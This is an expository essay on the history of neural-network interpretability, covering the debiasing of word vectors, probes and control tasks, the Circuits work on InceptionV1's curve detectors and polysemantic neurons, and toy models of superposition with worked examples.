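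| Vectors | Clusters, before | Clusters, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9 | 92.5 | 98.25 | 88.88 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 | 85.6 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

The small example shows how this can happen. Suppose captain is (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 0, 1) after the projection. If receptionist and hairdresser have a high second number like nurse, and boss and skipper have a high third number like captain, the second and third numbers still separate the two groups of words.

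Some of the remaining clustering may reflect subject matter rather than prejudice. Words about fashion would cluster together even if nobody associated fashion with women, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations. The distinction matters little in practice, because a program that sorts job applications could pick up on the clusters in either case.

Naming one gender direction had framed bias as something that one projection could remove. Both methods measured a word's bias by its position along that direction, so removing the direction brought the score to zero by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues did allow for a gender subspace with several dimensions, and they described "indirect bias", such as receptionist lying closer to softball than to football. But they checked how their method affected indirect bias with only a few examples. Gonen and Goldberg's test came almost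 three years later, although the clustering and classifiers it used were already ordinary tools in 2016. The definition probably contributed to the delay, because it supplied a score on which the problem already looked solved.

### Concepts chosen in advance

Bolukbasi and colleagues had started with a concept, gender, and then looked for its direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made this approach a general method for image networks. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things, perhaps as few as 30, and some random pictures. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the activations of one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped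 pictures.

The steps so far amount to a probe. The method then calculates how the network's score for "zebra" on a picture of a zebra would change if the activations moved slightly along v. If the score rises by 2 per unit of the first neuron and falls by 1 per unit of the second, and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The final result is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this share gives information about the network's output.

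A classifier will find a direction for any set of pictures, including a random one. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeping a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This filters out directions that arise by chance, but not those learned from badly chosen examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, so the direction may have reflected suits as much as chief executives.

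Choosing the concept first is useful when someone has a specific question, such as whether a classifier relies on gender. It also lets people test any concept they can illustrate with examples, whereas Network Dissection uses a fixed list. But it cannot discover a concept that nobody thought to test, or one that, as Joshi and colleagues note, people may not have words for yet. The method also returns exactly one direction per concept, even if the network represents the concept with several directions or none.

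### What a probe finds

Meanwhile, language researchers had trained probes for parts of speech, grammar and many other properties, often with high accuracy. But a powerful enough probe, with enough training data, can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so its accuracy may come from what the probe learned to compute rather than from what the model had already computed.

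Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a task that no network could have prepared them for. They studied ELMo, a language model of the time, and the labelling of words with 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word received a random label and kept it everywhere, so "run" might be number 12 in every sentence. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

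| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe's accuracy is 0.1 points higher on real labels and over 20 points higher on random ones, so its small advantage on real labels may come from extra capacity to memorise. Accuracy and selectivity can also lead to opposite conclusions about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

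Another check is to replace the trained network's vectors with random ones. Researchers later applied this control to sparse autoencoders too. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that in badly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. They cite Zhang and Bowman (2018) and Wieting and Kiela (2019), so this worry is older than control tasks.

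*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to random labels as a comparison because the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random label never changes, so the ideal solution is to memorise the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it the least selective of those compared, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels.

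Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections, but in modified form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched (copied into another run). Activations at early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat their controls.

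### Encoded, represented, used

A probe's accuracy had seemed to support three claims at once, and the dispute separated them. The weakest is that a layer encodes a property, meaning that some decoder can recover it from the activations. The second is that the layer represents the property, meaning that the network, rather than the decoder, has organised the information. The third is that the network uses the property, meaning that changing the information changes what the network does. These terms never became standard. Hewitt and Liang use "encode" for the second claim, as do Barez and colleagues when they explain what high selectivity indicates. Control tasks and random vectors help to distinguish encoding from representation, but they cannot show that the network uses the property.

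In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues tried to validate a probe's findings by intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues built a method around removing a property from a model's activations, and applied it to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Removing one direction can leave a property easy to recover, as earlier work on the gender direction had shown. So they trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear classifier could recover the property. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations and measured how much worse it did. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large deletion does some damage.

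An ordinary probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions suffered when that property was removed. A probe could easily detect a property that mattered little to the predictions. The removal method is also limited, because it removes only what a linear classifier can find, and BERT's later layers are nonlinear. If removing a property does little harm, BERT may not need it, or may still be using it in a form that the classifiers missed.

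## How features and circuits were defined in 2020

By 2020, vision researchers had mostly catalogued neurons, and language researchers had mostly looked for directions. In March of that year, Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay that called both neurons and directions "features" and called a group of connected features a "circuit". Most of its examples came from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network that classifies photographs into ImageNet categories. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal *Distill*.

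### Three claims and a glossary

The essay makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

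The essay's glossary also counts a single neuron as a direction. It defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. For directions n₁ and n₂ in adjacent layers with weight matrix W, the edge has weight n₁Wn₂ᵀ. For example, if a neuron's weights from two neurons in the layer below are 1 and 2, the edge to it from the direction (0.6, 0.8) in that layer has weight 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

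The glossary calls a feature "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that turns an input into one number. The average brightness of a photograph would qualify, and so would the value along a random direction. But the first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of networks, which suggests that networks are made of a definite set of parts. This makes more sense for what the glossary separately calls a "meaningful feature", one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

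The definition is also too broad in that it includes scalar functions of the input that no direction gives, such as the distance between a layer's activations and some fixed point. The glossary excludes such cases by adding that features in the essay are directions, "and often simply individual neurons". So the essay assumed that features are directions and did not test this against an alternative.

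Olah and colleagues meant the claims to be both empirical statements about what networks are like and normative statements about how it is useful to understand them. The normative part makes the claims harder to refute, because directions could remain a useful way to describe a network even if some features turned out not to be directions. It also makes the essay an open attempt to steer research. But the written definitions can't have prompted the project's first experiments, because Olah began working out how weights implement particular neurons in 2018 and presented the essay's ideas in a talk in 2019.

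### Cells, microscopes and motifs

Olah and colleagues modeled their three claims on Theodor Schwann's cell theory of 1839. Schwann's ideas that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, survive in modern biology. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong version of an idea can be worth stating even if it may be false. The comparison with cells also encouraged researchers to look for small, self-contained units that make up everything larger. A comparison with the weather, where storms have no fixed parts, would have suggested a different search.

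"Zoom In" used the microscope as an analogy for studying neural networks in detail, and proposed spending thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and weights. Most interpretability research instead tried to give a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

The term "circuit motif" came from systems biology, where it means a pattern of connections that recurs in a complex network, such as a network of genes that regulate each other. It gave researchers a reason to look for the same wiring in different places. One motif in InceptionV1 is "unioning over cases", which appears in how the model detects dog heads. Some neurons detect heads facing left and others detect heads facing right, and the two pathways inhibit each other over several layers. Later neurons then respond to a head facing either way. "Zoom In" suggests that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits.

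### The curve detector as a model experiment

The most thorough example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Images optimised to excite the neurons show curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite them most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite them moderately contain less perfect ones.
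3. They respond to computer-drawn curves near that orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When researchers rotate a photograph, one detector's activation falls and that of the next orientation's detector rises.
5. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. The neurons that use their output detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
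7. Researchers can set weights by hand, following this understanding, and get similar behaviour.

The fifth and most novel argument was based on the weights between neurons. The layer before mixed3b has simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects an early detector to a later one. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron is therefore excited by short pieces of curve with the right orientation at each point along its own curve. Suppose five positions along the curve have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of −0.2. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at all five positions, it adds 5 to the later neuron's input. If it has the same activation at five positions but only one lies on the curve, it adds 1 − 0.8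 = 0.2. An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the curve, so its activity there reduces the later neuron's input.

For the seventh argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network by hand in *Curve Circuits*. Its neurons responded to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations roughly as the real ones did.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain that reading weights can miss part of what a network computes. They usually examined only the largest weights, and did not know how much the many small ones mattered. To follow a connection across several layers, they multiplied the weights together and ignored the ReLU in between, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a neuron excites detector A with a weight of 1 and inhibits detector B with a weight of −1, and a later neuron adds A and B. Multiplying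 the weights along each path and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0. But if the first neuron's activation is 2, A is 2 and ReLU sets B to 0, so the later neuron receives 2. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in neurons that detect the boundaries of objects.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) split "these neurons detect curves" into four more precise claims. One is causality, meaning that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to occur with curves. This needed checking because many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons showed clocks. The others are generality (the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures), purity (they have no meaningful second function) and family (together they cover every orientation).

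To test purity, Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve. However, most of its activations were weak, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of those images. The researchers therefore weighted each image by the size of its activation. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 1 for each of 90 images and 30 for each of another 10, those 10 contribute 77% of the total activation (300 of 390). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity.

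Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. As evidence, they presented visualisations that revealed faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. They made these by optimising an image to excite the earlier neurons that had contributed to the neuron's firing. Many of those earlier neurons detect curves or lines themselves, so the visualisations were not an independent check. The claim of purity has weaker support than the claims of causality and generality.

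The claim about the curve detector family was partly wrong. The researchers' own plots showed gaps between the orientations, and they thought "double curve" neurons, which each respond to two orientations, helped fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same layer and found latents for curves in several of the missing orientations. One double curve neuron split mainly into two latents that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the third latent weakened and the other two strengthened.

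Some of the missing curve detectors seem to have existed as directions, which the 2020 definition of a feature allowed. The researchers could also draw curves in any orientation, so they could have trained a probe to look for a missing detector. They probably missed these detectors more because they went through the network neuron by neuron than because of how they defined a feature.

### Cats, cars and superposition

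Some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but the images optimised to activate the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing obvious in common. They used the term "pure" for a neuron with only one meaning.

Whether two properties are unrelated can depend on what the observer knows. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a 2024 post, describes a hypothetical component that is more active when a system is warmer and also when two separated gases mix. An observer might call it polysemantic, but a physicist would recognise that entropy is higher in both cases. The neuron that responds to cats and cars could also be tracking a single property that observers haven't recognised, but the separate images of cats and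 cars make this less likely.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The weight might be positive because the first neuron detects wheels and the second detects cars. But if the first neuron also responds to cat legs, cat legs will excite the second neuron too, and the weight alone doesn't show which connection is useful.

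Olah and colleagues used a car circuit to explain where polysemantic neurons might come from. In layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this "superposition", the first use of the word in the circuits work. Because the network had a pure car neuron and then mixed it with other things, they concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They suggested that sharing saves neurons, and that a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They did not test this explanation. Researchers developed the mathematics in 2022, when they studied superposition in small artificial networks.

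In the car circuit, "feature" can no longer mean a neuron, because the car feature continues into a layer where no neuron is devoted to it. Olah and colleagues recognised the problem and hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features. Gorton recounts that polysemantic neurons were an obstacle for the original project because its analysis was based on neurons. Researchers could describe the problem with the vocabulary they had, but they lacked a practical way to find the right directions.

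### Universality on anecdotal evidence

Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and "high-low frequency detectors" in the networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a sign of an object's edge against a blurred background. They had also seen a few low-level features recur in networks trained to recognise places. They called this evidence anecdotal. All the examples came from convolutional vision networks, and none involved a complex feature such as a dog's head.

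Earlier studies had found that neurons in separately trained networks can be highly correlated. The essay points out that this doesn't show the networks learned the same features, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also be correlated. A proper test would be to find the same features in several layers of many networks, then check whether the same weights connect them.

How far universality holds would affect what research is worth doing. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could compile what the essay calls a "periodic table of visual features" and apply it to new networks. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important networks one at a time, and start again whenever those networks changed.

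### The case for a natural science of networks

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to the fields without a paradigm that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described. Interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Some wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users. The essay proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism and making falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

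The essay concedes that such claims cover only a small part of a network's behaviour, but suggests that researchers could eventually build on them to explain the whole. It also defends qualitative results with the example of microscopes, which had been neglected for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through them, including the first picture of a cell. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) added that the discovery of cells led, many decades later, to the counting of white blood cells in cancer research. These successes show that qualitative work can produce useful results, but not how often it does.

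Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm and has gone through two "waves" within it, the second of which is now in crisis.

### Were the examples hand-picked?

Olah and colleagues wrote that "thousands of hours" with individual neurons had convinced them that most were understandable. The essay doesn't say how many they had understood, and readers saw only examples that the researchers had chosen. In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate, and that choosing examples by eye invites cherry-picking. They listed the essay among studies that based claims only on visualizations or other qualitative evidence. That is unfair to the work on curve detectors,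 because tests with drawn stimuli and an analysis of the neurons' weights had also supported those claims.

Leavitt and Morcos made the stronger point that such tests, like a probe's accuracy, do not show that the network depends on what they find. Their example of a very weak hypothesis was "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which is hard to refute because "foundation" is so vague. The essay's first claim is hard to refute for the same reason, because "fundamental unit" is also vague.

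Their example of a strong hypothesis also involves curves. If the network needs individual curve neurons, ablating them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and ablating more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network relies more on curve directions that combine several neurons, removing those directions should reduce accuracy more than ablating individual neurons. None of the seven arguments for curve detectors included this comparison, though ablation was already a common technique. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), mechanistic research has since stated falsifiable hypotheses more often, but they are usually only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

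Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimised images help people predict what activates InceptionV1's neurons. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a neuron, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were slightly better for neurons that Olah and colleagues had picked in 2017 as especially interpretable than for random ones, but not significantly so. This is some evidence against cherry-picking, though the main experiment had only ten participants.

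The test was also as easy as possible, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated it with 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had originally tuned the visualization method. When the test used photographs with slightly less extreme activations, in two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply, and with optimised images it was close to chance. People could recognise what activated a neuron most strongly but had a limited understanding of its ordinary behaviour.

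In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) questioned whether optimised images reflect how a network processes photographs. They first modified InceptionV1 so that the optimised images for its final layer could show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They then examined the unmodified network. If an optimised image for the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for the optimised cat image as to those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity to the optimised image increased only in the last third.

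They also proved that knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least is not enough to predict its response to other inputs without strong assumptions about the unit. They recommended using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

*Zoom In* had argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because the optimisation adds only what makes the neuron fire more. That is true of the optimised image, but Geirhos and colleagues found that photographs may excite the same unit through a different path in the network. They checked units in the final layer, and the case for curve detectors rests on much more than optimised images. The case for the dog-head detector is more vulnerable to this objection, because *Zoom In* treated an optimised image and a set of photographs as "already quite a strong argument" and left testing the circuit by editing its weights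 to a future article.

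## Superposition and the assumed feature, 2022

In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested superposition as the reason one neuron might respond to both cats and cars, but they did not test the idea. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested it on networks small enough to inspect completely. The group, which included Olah, was based mainly at the AI company Anthropic. They first had to separate features from neurons, because superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which would be impossible if every feature were a neuron.

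### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions:

- **Any function of the input.** This is close to the glossary of *Zoom In*. Their objection was that it puts mixtures on a level with their ingredients. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two.
- **A property that people can understand.** This leaves out whatever people don't understand yet. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described.
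- **A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Curves qualify, because curve detectors turn up in many vision models above a certain size.

"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with the large-network definition in mind. Under that definition, a small network can represent a feature without having a neuron for it, as long as some larger network would have one. Having a neuron was still the test of what counts as a feature, but the neuron could now be in a network that nobody had trained.

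Elhage and colleagues called this definition "slightly circular". They also expected even enormous networks to keep many features in superposition, although any particular feature should still get its own neuron eventually if features differ in importance. But they admitted that the definition is unhelpful for features that researchers have only hypothesised or have only seen in superposition, which are the features the superposition hypothesis is about.

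They also warned against settling on a definition too early, and cited *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how much research can depend on rethinking definitions. They were less tentative about how networks represent features. They assumed that each feature has a direction, and that a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. One reason they gave was that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step. They left features that might need several dimensions to an appendix.

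### The model

The toy model squeezes a list of n feature values, x, into a hidden layer of m dimensions, h, and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of adjustable constants called biases. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance, I:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

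Elhage and colleagues generated the feature values at random. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They made the features sparse because most real properties are rare. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King. They also assumed there are more useful features than neurons, since a language model might benefit from a feature for every person ever mentioned in writing.

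"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment on networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important features in a dimension each and ignored the other fifteen. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, as sparsity increased, the network began to store less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At the highest sparsity, every feature shared its dimensions with others. A larger experiment, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, had similar results.

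### Two features in one dimension

A case with two features is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose they are equally important and have to share one dimension. Each is active with probability p, and its value is then uniform between 0 and 1. If they have opposite directions, so that W = (1, −1), and the biases are zero, then h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are

x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

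When only one feature is active, the output matches the input exactly. The input (0.6, 0) gives h = 0.6, and the ReLU turns the unwanted second output of −0.6 into zero. When both are active, the features interfere. The input (0.6, 0.3) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0), so each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two inputs.

The squared error in such a case is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. For two uniform values, the smaller one has probability density 2(1 − t), so its average square is

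∫₀¹ 2(1 − t)t² dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

Twice this is 1/3. Since both features are active with probability p², the expected error is p²/3.

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always output the mean of the other, which is p/2. The expected error is then the variance of the missing feature, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7

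At p = 0.1, sharing adds an error of about 0.003, while dropping a feature adds about 0.031. At p = 0.8, sharing adds 0.213 and dropping a feature adds only 0.107. Sharing works well for rare features because they are seldom active at the same time.

Other arrangements are possible. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated some of the experiments, solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases. He found that when features are common and both matter, the best solution can be to give them similar weights of about 1/√2, so that the network outputs their average for both. With equal importance, the loss is also p/3 − p²/4. Training can also rescale the weights, so 4/7 is the break-even point between these particular arrangements, and a trained network may switch at a somewhat different value.

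*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case with features that are either on or off. If each feature is on 10% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 89% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the layer does represent.

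### Pairs and pentagons

The same trade-off explains the patterns in larger toy networks. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, and with zero biases, the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. Because of the ReLU, only directions with a positive overlap interfere. Opposite directions overlap negatively, so they add no loss until both features are active at once.

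A plane can hold at most four directions with no positive overlap between any two. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. It represented four features as two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, and negative biases help cut off the resulting noise. Elhage and colleagues found other regular shapes in higher dimensions, but thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model.

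### Privileged bases

The hidden dimensions in these experiments are not neurons in the strict sense. Like word vectors and the residual stream, the hidden layer can be rotated without changing the outputs, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has no privileged basis. Adding a ReLU to the layer creates one. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of a privileged basis, because it makes sense to ask whether an axis has one meaning only when the basis is privileged.

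A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but superposition works against this. To see which effect is stronger, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons (five neurons make ten pairs), and all the neurons were polysemantic.

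So the same kind of network can have clean neurons, polysemantic neurons or a mixture, depending on how rare its features are. A further experiment tested computation as well as storage, by training networks to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Again the neurons went from clean to polysemantic as the features became rarer, and the networks still approximated the answers.

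To make each picture of the ten-feature networks, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. They reported that typical solutions were often similar. Still, this procedure is suited to finding when polysemantic neurons are the best solution, and would hide those that arise by accident during training.

### The experiment supplies the features

The toy experiments showed that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which the superposition hypothesis requires. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated many of the results before the paper appeared.

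But Elhage and colleagues knew what the features were only because they had chosen the list x themselves, along with the features' sparsity and importance. They acknowledged that this knowledge is what makes toy models possible to study, and that for real models "we have no ground truth for what the features are". The experiments therefore show what a network does with a given list of sparse features, but not whether a photograph or a sentence comes with such a list, or what is on it.

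The red and blue eggs and cubes show that whether there is superposition depends on the list of features. Red cubes and blue eggs had opposite directions, and so did red eggs and blue cubes. If each kind of object counts as a feature, there are four features in two dimensions, arranged in the same opposite pairs as in the toy model. The same activations contain only two features in two dimensions, and no superposition, if the features are redness and cubeness.

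In principle, researchers could use the large-network definition to decide between the lists of features by training bigger networks and seeing which properties get neurons. But this only works if each neuron in the bigger network represents a single property, and researchers would have to judge that without an independent list.

Elhage and colleagues drew their evidence about real networks from comparing the toy model's predictions with what people had already observed. As predicted, real networks contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer. This is weak support, since polysemantic neurons had prompted the hypothesis in the first place. InceptionV1 provides better support because it has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Those layers detect more complex things, which are presumably rarer, and the toy model predicts more superposition for rarer features.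 However, nobody had measured how rare the features were.

### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest case, its features have separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents cats as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both. But there are only two features and their directions are at right angles, so half the sum of the two activations gives the exact amount of cat, and half the difference gives the exact amount of car, even when both are present.

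*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 post, sets out several reasons why this might happen even where a ReLU favours alignment with neurons. Training may stop at a solution that is good but not the best. If two properties usually occur together, one neuron may represent a blend of them. Or the computation may call for a mixture. A small network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

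xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Some of its neurons will then respond when either x or y is large. The post gives the example of a four-neuron network trained on this task, with more neurons than inputs. Those neurons look polysemantic to someone who expects the features to be x and y, but monosemantic to someone who takes them to be x + y and x − y.

The post adds two possibilities that do not assume features are directions. Networks might represent some features nonlinearly, or might memorise answers in a code that has no meaningful features. The post does not demonstrate any of these causes in a real model, and it accepts that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons.

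Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, demonstrated another cause in a toy network. A network starts training with random weights, so by chance one neuron will be slightly better than the rest at tracking a given feature. If training favours sparse activations, that neuron's lead grows until it is the only neuron representing the feature. But the same neuron may start with the lead for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and end up representing both. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

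Their model resembles the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, except that it has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the size of the activations. With n features and m neurons, two given features start with the same leading neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time their weights on it have the same sign, and the resulting interference drives at least one of them off. The other half of the time the signs are opposite, and the ReLU at the output keeps the features apart, as in the case worked out above. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

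n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well. The network always had enough neurons for every feature, so a shortage of neurons can't have caused the polysemanticity.

This toy model also has limits. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the work, notes that the penalty it used is not common in practice. The researchers also activated only one feature at a time, so two features on one neuron never collided. A commenter predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together.

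The result also complicates the definition of a feature as something a sufficiently large network would represent with its own neuron. A network with more neurons than features may still not have a separate neuron for each feature. The 2024 post reports that some small networks trained on absolute values and simple logic learned polysemantic solutions even when they were wide enough to reach zero loss every time. The definition might still hold if "sufficiently large" means a number of neurons well above the square of the number of features, but that is far larger than the phrase suggests.

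### How far researchers tested the alternatives

Researchers recognized early that superposition might not be the only explanation for polysemanticity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) appeared a month after the toy models paper and broadly agreed with it, but noted that polysemanticity has other causes. In November 2022, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* described superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. The vocabulary therefore did not prevent researchers from considering other explanations. But according to the 2024 post, many researchers and grantmakers treated "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as the same thing, which led to confused research proposals.

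Some tests on toy models also came quickly. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) varied the width of its networks and found that the share of monosemantic neurons was highest with one neuron per feature. The share was lower in wider networks, though more training might have raised it. Neurons also became more polysemantic as features became more common, the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues had found, so the effect of sparsity seems to depend on the set-up.

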